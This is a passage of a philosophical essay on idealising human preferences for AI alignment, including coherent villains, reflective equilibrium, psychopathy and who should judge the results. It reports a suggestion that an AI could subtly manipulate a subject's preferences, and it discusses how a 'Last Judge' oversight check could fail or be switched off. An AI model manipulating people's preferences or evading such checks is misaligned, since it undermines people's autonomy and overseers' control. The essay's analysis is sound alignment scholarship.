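3. The third sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, and extends his concern equally to every creature that can feel.
4. The fourth worries that nobody has clearly defined the ability to feel, so he includes all living things.
5. The fifth notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
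6. The sixth reflects that anything may be beautiful to somebody, and values everything.
7. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. Several readers thought the reasoning failed along the way. One pointed out that the later steps enlarge the class of things that count as "others" without increasing anybody's concern for others. Another replied to the fourth step that living things can differ greatly in how much they feel even if there is no sharp line between those that feel and those that don't. These are good objections, and a careful thinker might well stop at step three or four. But someone has to notice the mistake, and each of the later Armstrongs is satisfied with his own argument.

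Yudkowsky replied to the post with a short imaginary scene. He shows an AI the sequence as an example of how idealisation should not work, and the AI asks him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Another reader continued the scene. The human admits he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks for a rule for deciding which ways of making him cleverer are safe.

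Armstrong does not accept the seventh Armstrong's values merely because the first would reach them by a path of his own choosing. Now that he knows where the path leads, he says, he would choose another. He gives the final values no credit for having developed from his own, just as he would not endorse the values of the Nazi he might become under pressure.

Armstrong's remedy is to tie each step to the starting self. He told the Future of Life Institute that the seventh Armstrong would have to be good by the standards of all six earlier versions. Suppose each version will accept a successor whose values differ from his own by at most one unit. After six changes, the seventh Armstrong could be six units away from the first. If every version must also stay within two units of the first, the seventh can be at most two units away. Real values have no such unit, so a designer would have to decide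 how to measure the distance and how much to allow.

Another difficulty with the remedy is that its result can depend on which question the AI asks the starting self. Suppose Anton is ashamed of his malice, and the AI shows him a reformed Anton who would help the neighbours. The reformed Anton fails the test if the AI asks the original Anton which outcome he wants, because he still ranks helping them last, but passes if it asks what sort of man he would like to be. Armstrong's wording, which concerns what the starting self would think is good, favours the second question. That question gives a good result for Anton, but Huck would answer it by wishing he had turned Jim in.

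A reader of the 2013 post pointed out that if an AI never gives people values they now find objectionable, a committed racist will never accept a version of himself who is not racist. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because the same argument would lead to rights for women. The man rejects a good conclusion because he has not yet followed the steps that lead to it, and the first Armstrong might sometimes do the same. As a compromise, the first reader suggested letting the AI take a person only two or three steps from where they started. This would stop Armstrong long before he reached the rocks, but it would still allow both Anton to start helping his neighbours and Bela to drive his out, since each change took only one step.

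## Whether full reflection would make a cruel person good

If an AI lets a subject take only two or three steps of self-improvement, he may stop long before he reaches anything better. It could instead work out what he would want at the end of all his reflection, when he knew every relevant fact and had no contradictions left. Someone might hope that nobody could think so clearly and still be cruel. The hope amounts to a short argument:

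1. An idealised self has full information and coherent preferences.
2. Anyone with full information and coherent preferences would give up moral flaws such as cruelty.
3. So idealising a person removes their moral flaws.

Line 1 is a definition and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, so the dispute is mainly about line 2. Everyday cases give line 2 some support. Bela stopped wanting to drive his neighbours out when he learnt that they were not thieves, and many real bigots believe false things about the people they hate.

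"Anyone" could mean every possible person, or only the people a designer is likely to meet. A single invented villain is enough to refute the claim about every possible person, provided he really is possible, but the claim about people a designer is likely to meet depends on evidence about real people. "Coherent" is also ambiguous. If a person counts as coherent only when they give everyone's suffering its proper weight, line 2 is true by definition, and it doesn't help a designer who doesn't already know the proper weight.

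### Villains with nothing left to correct

A common way to argue with a bigot is to ask how he would like being treated the same way. An official who thinks foreigners should go without running water ought to accept that he should go without it too if he turns out to be a foreigner. Most bigots would balk at this, and would have to drop the principle or invent an exception for themselves.

Suppose a clerk finds adoption papers showing that both of the official's natural parents were foreigners. The official reads them, goes home and turns off his own water. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this sort of person a fanatic, someone who accepts his own death if he turns out to belong to the group he hates. He is more consistent than most bigots, and asking how he would like to be treated that way doesn't change his mind.

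Even if the official had full information and imagined the foreigners' lives vividly, he would learn only how strong their wishes are. He would not have to give those wishes any weight. A torturer may know exactly how much his victim wants him to stop. Suppose the official's wish for dry taps has a strength of 9, and each of a hundred families wants water with a strength of 6. If he counted their wishes as his own, the total would be 600 against 9, and he would lay the pipes. But to count them that way, he needs a principle such as "a wish counts equally whoever has it". All the moral content of this argument for laying the pipes comes from that principle, and he can reject it without contradicting himself.

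Asking "How would you like it?" also has no effect on a man who simply wants foreigners' taps to run dry, because he makes no claim about what they deserve and so has no principle to apply to himself.

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula is a villain of this second kind, an imagined version of the Roman emperor who tortures people for fun and whose values all fit together. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks such a person is possible and need not be making any mistake. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, on her view, a fact is a reason for someone to act if their judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

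This view leaves room for error. For example, the landlord's judgement that he should turn foreigners away fails if he also thinks a decent man needs a good reason to do so. Caligula judges that the fun of torturing a prisoner is a reason to do it. Scrutiny could overturn this judgement only if it conflicted with another of his, such as that pain is bad whoever feels it, but he has no conflicting judgement. So he has a reason to torture the prisoner, and according to Guardo that reason is conclusive.

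Street calls people like Caligula "ideally coherent eccentrics". *Moral Lottery* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes her listing him beside a man who counts grass and another who clasps his hands. Part of her defence seems to be that moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall. Other people can then call the torture immoral, and lock Caligula up, while admitting that he has no reason of his own to stop. That makes her view less shocking, but it gives no reason to expect that reflection would reform him. Street thinks human beings have similar reasons only because they happen to share a nature and similar circumstances. Two people who began with very different values could reflect perfectly and still have very different values.

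### Monstrous starting judgements

Philosophers often ask for more than consistency. In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people must start from considered judgements, made in circumstances suitable for moral thinking, and their principles must fit, explain and extend those judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the wide version requires a person to consider every description to which they might plausibly conform their judgements, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls proposed the method partly because people's existing views contain irregularities and distortions.

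Suppose the official has eight considered judgements. Six are that a countryman's suffering is a reason to help, and two are that a foreigner's suffering is not. He compares two principles.

| Principle | Judgements about countrymen it fits | Judgements about foreigners it fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's suffering matters | 6 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Only my own people's suffering matters | 6 | 2 | 8 of 8 |

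The second principle fits his two judgements about foreigners better. The first is simpler, and he might drop those judgements for its sake if he held them loosely, but he is surer of them than of any argument for simplicity.

The wide method requires him to study the case for the first principle. Someone might argue that birthplace is an accident and so can't affect how much a person's suffering matters. He could answer that parentage is also an accident, yet nobody blames parents for favouring their own children. That is a poor answer, since favouring one's own children doesn't involve wanting other children to go thirsty. He can still say that his contempt needs no further justification, just as other people think their kindness needs none.

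The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have argued that someone who starts with monstrous judgements can also reach reflective equilibrium. A designer who wanted to admit only reasonable judgements at the start couldn't select them by calmness or certainty, because the official is equally calm and certain in his judgements about his countrymen and about foreigners. The designer would need a moral view about which judgements are reasonable, and reaching equilibrium was supposed to provide that view.

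### Whether valuing anything means valuing everyone

Christine Korsgaard thinks the villain has overlooked a commitment he already has. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in other people as well as in themselves. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
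2. They find reasons in what they take themselves to be, for example a parent or a citizen.
3. These roles matter to them only because they are beings who need reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this their humanity.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, which means that people can share them.
6. So they must value other people's humanity too.

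G. A. Cohen put the case of a Mafioso to Korsgaard. If roles give people reasons, a gangster's role seems to give him reasons to do terrible things, just as a nurse's gives her reasons to look after the sick. But Korsgaard's argument doesn't stop at roles. If the Mafioso asks why it matters whether he is loyal and strong, the argument leads him to value his own humanity. It then leads him to value the humanity of the shopkeeper he is about to beat up, which he can't do while remaining a gangster.

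This argument works only if the Mafioso keeps asking what justifies his values. A real Mafioso might never start, but an idealised one would presumably ask every such question, and an AI could follow the reasoning for him. If Korsgaard is right, the official's cruelty conflicts with something he already values, so an AI could remove the cruelty without relying on anyone else's standards.

Caligula could accept everything up to step 4, since he already values himself. Morality comes in at step 5, which Korsgaard defends by appealing to Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If words could not have meaning for one person alone, perhaps reasons could not have force for one person alone either. But Caligula can understand the prisoner's screams, agree that the pain gives the prisoner a reason to want the torture to stop, and still deny that it gives *him* one. A defender of Korsgaard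 could reply that hearing a plea as a plea, and not just as noise, already means treating it as a claim on oneself. That may be true of most people, but it is much harder to show that it must be true of everyone who can think.

Another objection, from David Enoch, applies to any attempt to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. A villain who learns that every true agent values humanity could say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who plans and acts much as an agent does but doesn't value humanity, and it isn't obvious what he would lose.

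Korsgaard's argument is compatible with the earlier proof that reversing a coherent ordering leaves it coherent, because she means more by consistency than meeting the four axioms. The axioms deal only with how a person ranks gambles, while she is concerned with consistency in how a person lives, as the title of Gibbard's discussion of her lectures, *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), suggests. An AI that adjusted the official's preferences until they met the axioms would not find the conflict she describes. To find it, the AI would have to examine his reasons for having those preferences and be right about step 5.

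### Whether rational people would agree

Michael Smith claims that fully rational people would converge in their desires. If so, the official and the foreigners would want the same thing done about the water once they had all reflected enough.

Anton and Bela could converge by both becoming kind or by both becoming cruel. Smith's claim that they would converge therefore helps the neighbours only if they would converge on decent desires, and a villain can reject any argument that simply assumes this.

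It is also unclear what would make the two men agree. Each can make his own preferences consistent without moving closer to the other. Two accountants who add up the same column and get different totals know that someone has made a mistake, because they are trying to find the same number. Anton would have to see his disagreement with Bela in the same way, but he may say that he wants the neighbours gone and isn't trying to find a correct answer.

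Smith also connects moral judgement with motivation. On his preferred version of the connection, as Wonderly reports it in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, someone who judges an act to be wrong is either motivated not to do it or practically irrational. By this standard, a villain who knows he is doing wrong and feels no reluctance is irrational. But the official doesn't judge it wrong to leave the taps dry, so he can leave them dry without being irrational in this way.

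### Whether an aim can be irrational in itself

Derek Parfit thought that some aims are irrational because of their content, however well they fit with everything else a person wants. His best-known example is a man who cares about his pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt, and his preferences don't conflict. If he is still irrational, rationality requires more than information and coherence, and the official may be irrational too.

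Street defends the man. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell describes two ways Street interprets the case and adds a third.

On the first interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday he is horrified by the operation he has booked, almost as if a new person had taken over his body for the day. His earlier self then seems more like someone who has arranged for another person to suffer than someone with a strange attitude to his own pain.

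On the second, he remains indifferent all through Tuesday. He feels the pain with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals, so perhaps he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. Street thinks this man is not so obviously irrational when people imagine him in detail. Chappell replies that the date no longer matters. If someone locked the man in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it won't bother him, which is quite sensible.

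Chappell's own version removes this complication. The man's psychology is the same every day, and he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. If he mistook the day for a Wednesday, the pain would feel as bad as it ever does. He must choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering while he believes that it is Wednesday.
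- On Wednesday, it gives him moderate suffering.

If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he is the man Parfit described, and Chappell still finds him irrational. This seems a good reply to the claim that the man only looks irrational because people haven't imagined him properly. But the judgement that someone who picks Tuesday is irrational rests on an intuition, and Street can say that she doesn't share it.

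The official also differs from the Tuesday man, who ignores only his own pain. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit held that everyone has a reason to avoid their own future agony, whatever they now want, and that people can grasp this in much the way they grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. He thought they can also have reasons to prevent other people's agony. The official's distinction between countrymen and foreigners does look a bit like the Tuesday man's distinction between days, since thirst feels the same to both groups. But an egoist who cares equally about every day of his own life can find the Tuesday man absurd and still ignore the foreigners. The case against the official therefore depends on Parfit's claim about other people, which the official will say isn't self-evident to him.

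Street's best-known objection to views like Parfit's is an evolutionary debunking argument. As Guardo sets it out, someone who believes in objective reasons has two options. They can say that natural selection had nothing to do with those reasons, but then most evolved values are probably wrong. Or they can say that selection favoured people who could perceive the true reasons, but there is a simpler hypothesis. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, which explains why people care about their children whether or not it is independently true that children matter.

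Guardo is sympathetic to Street but thinks she is too quick to dismiss the possibility that people know almost nothing about what they have reason to do. That possibility is unattractive, but it is at least coherent, and being unattractive isn't evidence that it is false.

*Moral Lottery* quotes Street comparing people who think they can see the truth about value, when so many other possible people can't, to someone who insists without evidence that he has won the New York Lottery. Chappell objects mainly to the odds. Every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but there is no obvious reason to start by treating "agony is bad" and "agony is good" as equally likely. That seems right, though Caligula would presumably consider "agony is bad" the less likely of the two.

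Guardo's argument also raises a problem for line 1. Street extends her view to reasons for belief, so what counts as good evidence for someone also depends on their starting point. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts the conclusions that her other beliefs make likely, but not when a conclusion would leave her severely depressed. Suppose the landlord makes a similar exception for conclusions that would make him ashamed. By his own standards, he would then never have to accept the clerk's records of rent paid on time. An AI that corrected his belief anyway would be applying the designer's standard of evidence. Most people will think the designer is entitled to do that, but it means that even the factual part of an idealisation doesn't come entirely from the subject.

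Even if Parfit is right, and the official comes to see that his contempt is irrational, he might still feel it. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), the interviewer asks whether argument could remove people's deep tendency to care more about the future than the past. Parfit answers that argument might change the attitude itself, or only people's beliefs about whether it is justified. On the more pessimistic view, people are "lumbered with certain attitudes" even after seeing that these are irrational.

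Wonderly mentions patients who may show this kind of gap. According to the philosopher Adina Roskies, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region, kept their normal moral beliefs but were no longer inclined to act on them. An idealised official might likewise know that he ought to lay the pipes but not want to. To rule this out, a designer would have to define the idealised self as someone who both sees the true reasons and responds to them.

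### What psychopathy shows about real people

The fanatic and Caligula are invented examples, but a designer will be dealing with real people. Perhaps the people who care least about others also reason badly. If so, an idealisation that corrected their reasoning might make them better people, even if it would not improve Caligula.

Psychopathy is an obvious test case. Clinicians usually diagnose it by scoring twenty characteristics, including callousness, impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, from 0 to 2 each. The average person scores about 4 out of 40, and a diagnosis requires 30. Psychopaths typically score average or above on intelligence tests. Wonderly, whose chapter surveys the philosophical debate, stresses that they are not especially sadistic, so most of them are probably closer to being indifferent to others' suffering than to enjoying it, as Caligula did.

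Psychopaths' practical reasoning does go wrong. In a case from the psychologist Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party stopped to buy beer and found that he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that psychopaths are at best rational in the short term, that they use means out of all proportion to their ends, and that their ambitions are often unrealistic and quickly abandoned. Heidi Maibom adds that they overestimate their own abilities and are slow to change course when things go badly. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti take a more generous view after reviewing experiments on learning. They suggest that psychopaths sometimes miss the information that would show them how to get what they want, but can use it once they have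 it.

Suppose an AI repaired all of this in the man who wanted beer. He would see that a short walk home for his wallet was better than risking a long prison sentence. The attendant would be safe that evening, but only because the robbery wasn't worth the risk. If the till had held a fortune and the street had been empty, the repaired man might have robbed the place more carefully. An AI acting on his preferences would make much of this repair automatically, because it would plan for him. It would correct the clumsiness that might have got him caught without making him care about the attendant.

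Other deficits are closer to morality. Kennett thinks a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire is a reason to act, and must be guided by the answer. Children begin to develop this ability, along with self-control, at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. Psychologists test whether people can tell the two apart by asking about acts like pulling someone's hair and wearing pyjamas to school. Most four-year-olds treat hair-pulling as more serious, and as less dependent on what an authority permits. In early studies, psychopaths had considerable difficulty making this distinction. Kennett and Steve Matthews conclude that the capacities that hold a person's life together over time are the same ones that make people responsive to moral claims. If that is true, repairing those capacities in a cruel person would also make them responsive to moral claims.

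The evidence for this is mixed. In later research, psychopaths did fairly well on a modified version of the test, though that version may be easier. Two abilities can also appear at the same age without one causing the other, just as children lose their milk teeth at about the age when they learn to read. Wonderly points out that psychopaths' moral deficits seem far more severe than their general deficits in reasoning. If bad reasoning caused the moral deficits, we would expect the two to be closer in severity.

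Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols think the problem is emotional. On Prinz's account, psychopaths feel too little fear and sadness to develop guilt, or distress at other people's pain. Giving them these feelings might well give them some concern for others, but whether that would count as repairing their reasoning is disputed. Maibom points out that a lack of negative emotion damages a rational ability if it stops people from learning through reward and punishment. That is fair, but someone who learns well from punishment may learn only what gets him punished. Gary Watson describes psychopaths as seeing moral demands as nothing more than coercive pressure. A psychopath who learnt faster could respond to that pressure more skilfully and still see the demand only as pressure. This is also a problem for the idea that hearing a plea means recognising a claim.

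Some of what psychopaths lack is knowledge. One convicted rapist said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. He was wrong about what fear is like for other people, and full information would correct him. Kennett and Matthews suggest that psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves in the past or future, and Neil Levy argues that this obstructs their grasp of what it means to harm a person. A man who came to see his own life as a whole might find it easier to see other people's lives that way. Wonderly thinks the capacity to value others is closely tied to the capacity to value oneself. But she also mentions narcissists, who seem to value themselves and not other people, so valuing oneself doesn't guarantee valuing others.

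None of the arguments in Wonderly's survey depends on a case where someone's practical reasoning recovered and concern for others came with it. So repairing practical reasoning might help some psychopaths, particularly if their emotions were repaired too. It would not help the official, because he already plans well, controls himself, learns from his mistakes and has plenty of feeling for his countrymen.

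### What each view predicts for the official

The table applies each view to the official after he has learnt all the facts and removed every contradiction.

| View | What he wants | What would make him lay the pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Dry taps, and he has reason to want them | Different values at the start |
| Korsgaard | Water for everyone | Following his own reasons to the end |
| Smith | Whatever all fully rational people would want | A common end point that includes concern for foreigners |
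| Parfit | Possibly still dry taps, but he is mistaken | Seeing that the foreigners' suffering matters, and responding to it |
| Prinz and Nichols | Probably dry taps, unless his feelings change | Feeling for foreigners what he feels for his countrymen |

Street and Parfit disagree about whether the official is making a mistake, but on both views he could know all the facts, be fully consistent, and still be cruel. Someone who accepts Parfit's view can still defend line 2 by also requiring the idealised self to respond to the true reasons, but then the designer or the AI has to find out what those reasons are. Only Korsgaard, and Smith if the point of agreement is decent, would support line 2 without an added requirement, and each relies on a step that a clever villain could reject.

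Line 2, then, is probably false as a claim about every possible person. It may often be true of actual people, because many of them, like Bela, have decent preferences that better information would bring out. There is much less reason to believe it of the official, who has no concern for foreigners that the facts could bring out.

Running the idealisation would not settle the philosophical dispute, because each side could explain a result that seemed to count against it. If the idealised official still wanted the taps dry, Korsgaard could say he hadn't finished reflecting, and if he laid the pipes, Street could say he must have cared a little about the foreigners all along.

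## Who decides that reflection has gone well

Suppose an AI works out what the official would want after all his reflection, and he would still want the taps dry. Before the AI acts on that answer, somebody has to decide whether the reflection went well. The same question would come up if he would instead want running water for everyone, since the official might complain that the AI had ruined him. The judge could be the official as he is now, his idealised self, the designer who chose the procedure, or somebody outside the arrangement.

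### The subject as he is now

The official has an obvious claim to judge what becomes of his preferences, because they are his. He also has only his current values to start from. Armstrong's possible future selves, the Nazi and the saint, would each presumably approve of how they had turned out, so Armstrong has to choose between them using at least some of the values he has today. He told the Future of Life Institute that he is wary of any process that looks only for a morality that approves of itself, because a person's values could change by any amount before that happened.

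The official can follow the same advice. Suppose the AI shows him two future selves, one who lays pipes for the foreigners and one who has found a cheaper way to keep them thirsty. He would see the first as a traitor and the second as a good public servant. Armstrong's present values lead him to prefer the saint because he is already fairly decent.

Armstrong does not give the present self a complete veto, since some preferences rest on false beliefs and have to change. He also expects people to reject almost any synthesis of their preferences simply because a machine produced it and handed it to them. If he is right, a subject's rejection is very weak evidence against the synthesis. Armstrong suggests involving the subject in the construction. He also suggests that designers who are confident U_H is safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate the subject's preferences towards it. But approval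 obtained this way would no longer be a check on the synthesis.

The imagined eighteenth-century man who refused to give black people rights could also use such a veto to block moral progress. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, thinks even people on the right side of an argument might do this. He writes that if the abolitionists of 1800 could see the America of 2000, most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there.

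One could instead ask the subject what he would want once he had lived through the change. *Models of preferences in distant situations* illustrates a problem with this, using the example of a person who becomes poor. Their preferences may depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment made them poor, so an AI that can influence how they become poor can influence the answer. Using the person's present preferences avoids this problem, but those preferences may be wrong for the new situation, and the person may end up angry at a past self whose preferences still constrain them. In the official's case, what he would want after a year among the foreigners might depend on whether a foreign family had nursed him through a fever or a foreign burglar had robbed him.

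When the philosopher Richard Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, he noticed that his current values might favour staying childless while his future values as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he treats himself as a group of selves with different values who have to decide together. Suppose the official's present self scores the pipes at −9, and his self after a good year among the foreigners scores them at +6. With equal weights, the total is −3 and the foreigners get no water. If the later self counts double, the total is +3 and they get it.

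So somebody has to set the weights and decide which possible selves belong to the collective. Armstrong considers something similar, averaging a person's present preferences with their "reasonable" future ones, if someone can define "reasonable". The definition would have to exclude the future Nazi, but one written by the official might also exclude the saint.

### His idealised self

The idealised self knows more than the present one and has had longer to think. Yudkowsky gives an example of why this might matter. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that if he felt less of it he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of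 Fred's "volition", his word for what a person would want after corrections of this kind.

Here the idealised Fred is plainly the better judge, but partly because the actual Fred already believes that hatred doesn't justify killing. The official has no such belief about contempt and water.

#### Why an idealised opinion should count for more

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies preferring the idealised self's opinion. People trust someone with good eyesight and a working clock to tell them the time because there is a fact about what time it is, and those conditions help that person get it right. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anybody's attitudes can defend careful reflection in the same way. But many philosophers who appeal to idealised selves think that things are valuable only because of people's attitudes. On their view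 there is no independent fact to get right, so they need some other reason to give the attitudes of a calm and informed official more weight than those of the actual one. They could say that idealising gives a more believable list of values, but Enoch thinks that defence makes idealising ad hoc.

David Sobel replied that a person's attitudes are attitudes towards things as they really are. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) retells Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he believes it is gin, when it is petrol. Telling him the truth helps him respond to the actual drink. Explaining why his informed desire matters more does not require an independent fact about value.

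Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it justifies only enough idealising to remove misunderstandings. It gives no reason to add sympathy or a wish to be a better person. The official already knows what life without running water is like, and his wish for the foreigners to live that way doesn't rest on a misunderstanding, so a designer who relies on Sobel's reply has no reason to change him.

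#### Going round in circles

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with some sympathy for the idealising view, asks which procedure produces a person's ideal self. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. An altruist might call its effect brainwashing before reading it but would call it insight afterwards. This raises the question of whether his idealised self should have read the book.

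Carlsmith doubts that the facts determine whether a person should judge when calm or when emotional, or how much to value simplicity against intuition. The designer could ask the subject which idealisation procedure he prefers, but he may be undecided, and if his preference settles the matter, nobody can say he chose badly. To find out which procedure he would prefer if he were idealised, she must first know how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

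Accepting any procedure that the resulting person approves of is a poor way out of the circle, because bad procedures can easily produce that approval too. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could come to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how this test could make things worse. Its example is Dave, a possible result of extrapolating somebody's mind, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Suppose an AI extrapolates the official in four ways. Three produce scrupulous men who can see faults in the procedure, and the fourth produces a Dave. If the result has to approve of the procedure, the AI rejects the three scrupulous men and lets Dave speak for the official.

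Even without the circularity, there may be no single answer. Carlsmith suggests that a person's conclusions could depend on the order in which they read certain books, or on the weather. More checking doesn't obviously help, because any amount seems arbitrary. If ten copies of a person spend a thousand years thinking about each step, he sees no reason not to use a hundred copies or give them longer. He does hope for partial agreement. Hardly any of his own plausible ideal selves would devote themselves to torturing cats, so he can be fairly confident that it would be a mistake for him. Similarly, the official's ideal selves might disagree about music and religion but all agree about the taps.

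Horne raises a similar difficulty with the example of Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and an interesting life, and above all to protect the environment. With full information she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker, but she might also become an eco-terrorist who finds blowing up power stations deeply fulfilling. All of these ideal selves developed from the same woman, yet the gentler ones and the terrorist would horrify each other.

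Horne would let the actual person choose, with complete freedom, which ideal self has authority. Carlsmith reaches a similar view. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject such a self. This freedom helps people who fear an evil idealised self, but the official could also use it to reject any ideal self who wants to lay the pipes.

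### The designer

Perhaps the designer should judge, since she already makes most of the decisions. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his procedure contains many assumptions of his own, including his doubts about moral realism and his worry about oversimplifying. These assumptions apply by default unless the subject has meta-preferences strong enough to override them. Section 2.8 of the agenda therefore distinguishes the designers' preferences about how the synthesis should work from the subject's. Designers should either let the subject's preferences change the settings automatically or be aware that they are overriding him. Armstrong thinks some overriding may be inevitable, because most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

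Suppose the designer gives extra weight to what people say when they are calm. The official has no opinion about this, so her choice doesn't override him. But suppose he also tells the AI that disloyal feelings should count for nothing, and his only disloyal feeling is a slight fondness for a foreign clerk. If the designer lets his instruction change the settings, she helps him remove one of the few preferences that might have benefited a foreigner. If she refuses, she overrides him on something he cares about.

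She has good reason to refuse, because she can take account of what happens to the foreigners even if the official doesn't agree that it matters. A judge who depends on his approval can't protect them as directly.

But designing software doesn't make a person good. Yudkowsky writes that whoever programs the first superintelligence has "no special moral privileges", and he looked for ways to refer the moral questions back to humanity, though he admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A designer who hands the question back to the official is also making a decision, because she knows what he will say. And if the official is paying for the AI, he can look for a designer who shares his opinion of foreigners.

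### An outside judge

Moral philosophers have often imagined an outside judge with no stake in the result. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that moral claims are claims about how any ideal observer would react. His observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. "Disinterested" means the observer has no interest in anything that can be picked out only by a name or by a word such as "my", which rules out a preference for *my* countrymen.

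The competent moral judges John Rawls described in a 1951 paper are closer to real people. They need only average intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world. They must be reasonable, which includes keeping an open mind and allowing for their own biases. They must also have a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests in conflict. This means imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them, and not judging the interests' worth by one's own preferences.

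| Condition | Whose condition | Does the official meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the relevant facts | Firth and Rawls | Yes |
| Imagines other people's lives vividly | Firth and Rawls | Yes |
| Is consistent | Firth | Yes |
| Keeps an open mind and allows for bias | Rawls | Perhaps |
| Has no special attachment to one group | Firth | No |
| Weighs interests by what they mean to those who have them | Rawls | No |

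The official clearly fails only the last two conditions, which require him to be impartial or sympathetic. He would still have his contempt if he were knowledgeable, imaginative and consistent, like the coherent villains discussed earlier. So when an ideal observer or a competent judge decides that the foreigners should have water, it is partly because of moral conditions that Firth and Rawls included from the start.

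Firth thought his conditions described what people already look for when they decide whose moral opinion to trust. Rawls refused to define competent judges by the verdicts they reach, because that would be circular, and he criticised ideologies that reserve the knowledge of justice for one race or class. These are good reasons for such conditions, and a town choosing a magistrate would want much the same qualities. But the official doesn't have to accept them, so a designer who uses such a judge to correct him can't claim that his own reflection corrected him.

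Firth's conditions may not be enough even for a designer who accepts them. Someone could hate all red-haired people and say whom he hates without using a name or the word "my". To exclude him, Firth would have to rely on the other conditions, such as the observer's being normal, and the exclusion would then depend largely on ordinary human sympathy.

#### The Last Judge

An AI can't consult an ideal observer, so a designer would need either a real person or a simulation. Yudkowsky discusses appointing a person as "Last Judge", who would look at the future the AI is about to bring about and return a single bit, 1 to approve it or 0 to forbid it. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, because even a very good future will contain things that horrify people today. Yudkowsky was unsure whether his plan needed such a judge and thought one would be hard to set up safely.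 In his agenda, Armstrong calls a Last Judge a sensible precaution, especially when an error would do more harm than perfection would do good.

If the official were the subject, the judge would see a province with excellent schools and no water for foreigners. She can only approve or forbid the whole outcome, so she can't keep the schools and also ask for foreigners to have water. The designers could alter the AI and come back to her, but if they repeat this until she is satisfied, her standards will increasingly shape the result.

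How tolerant should the judge be? Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed futures are terrible. A strict judge stops 8 of the terrible ones but also 27 of the 90 good ones, while a more tolerant judge stops 5 terrible ones and 9 good ones.

| Judge | Terrible futures approved | Good futures approved | Terrible share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Strict | 2 | 63 | About 3% |
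| Tolerant | 5 | 81 | About 6% |

In this invented example, either judge is well worth having, but neither makes the result safe. The broad-mindedness that Yudkowsky wants also has a drawback when the person being idealised is cruel, because a judge who has learnt to distrust her own horror may distrust it when she sees the taps.

The designers might decide to idealise the judge too, so that she understands what she is looking at. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this brings back all the problems of idealising the subject. In its main example, the designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is and extrapolate something that resembles him in many details but isn't human. The resulting mind understands the mistake perfectly. But because it knows it did not come from a human, it is uncomfortable stopping anything humans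 have started, so it approves a terrible AI. Steve can't object because he doesn't understand what is wrong, and the AI has no reason to object.

This story is contrived, and *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* presents it as one of many possible failures. Some of the others are more ordinary. The off switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. A sensible team might also see the judge reject one design after another, conclude that the judge is faulty, and switch it off because a rival is about to launch something worse. A judge can still be useful, but a team that thinks it makes design mistakes harmless might be safer without one.

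### Whether a designer can stay neutral

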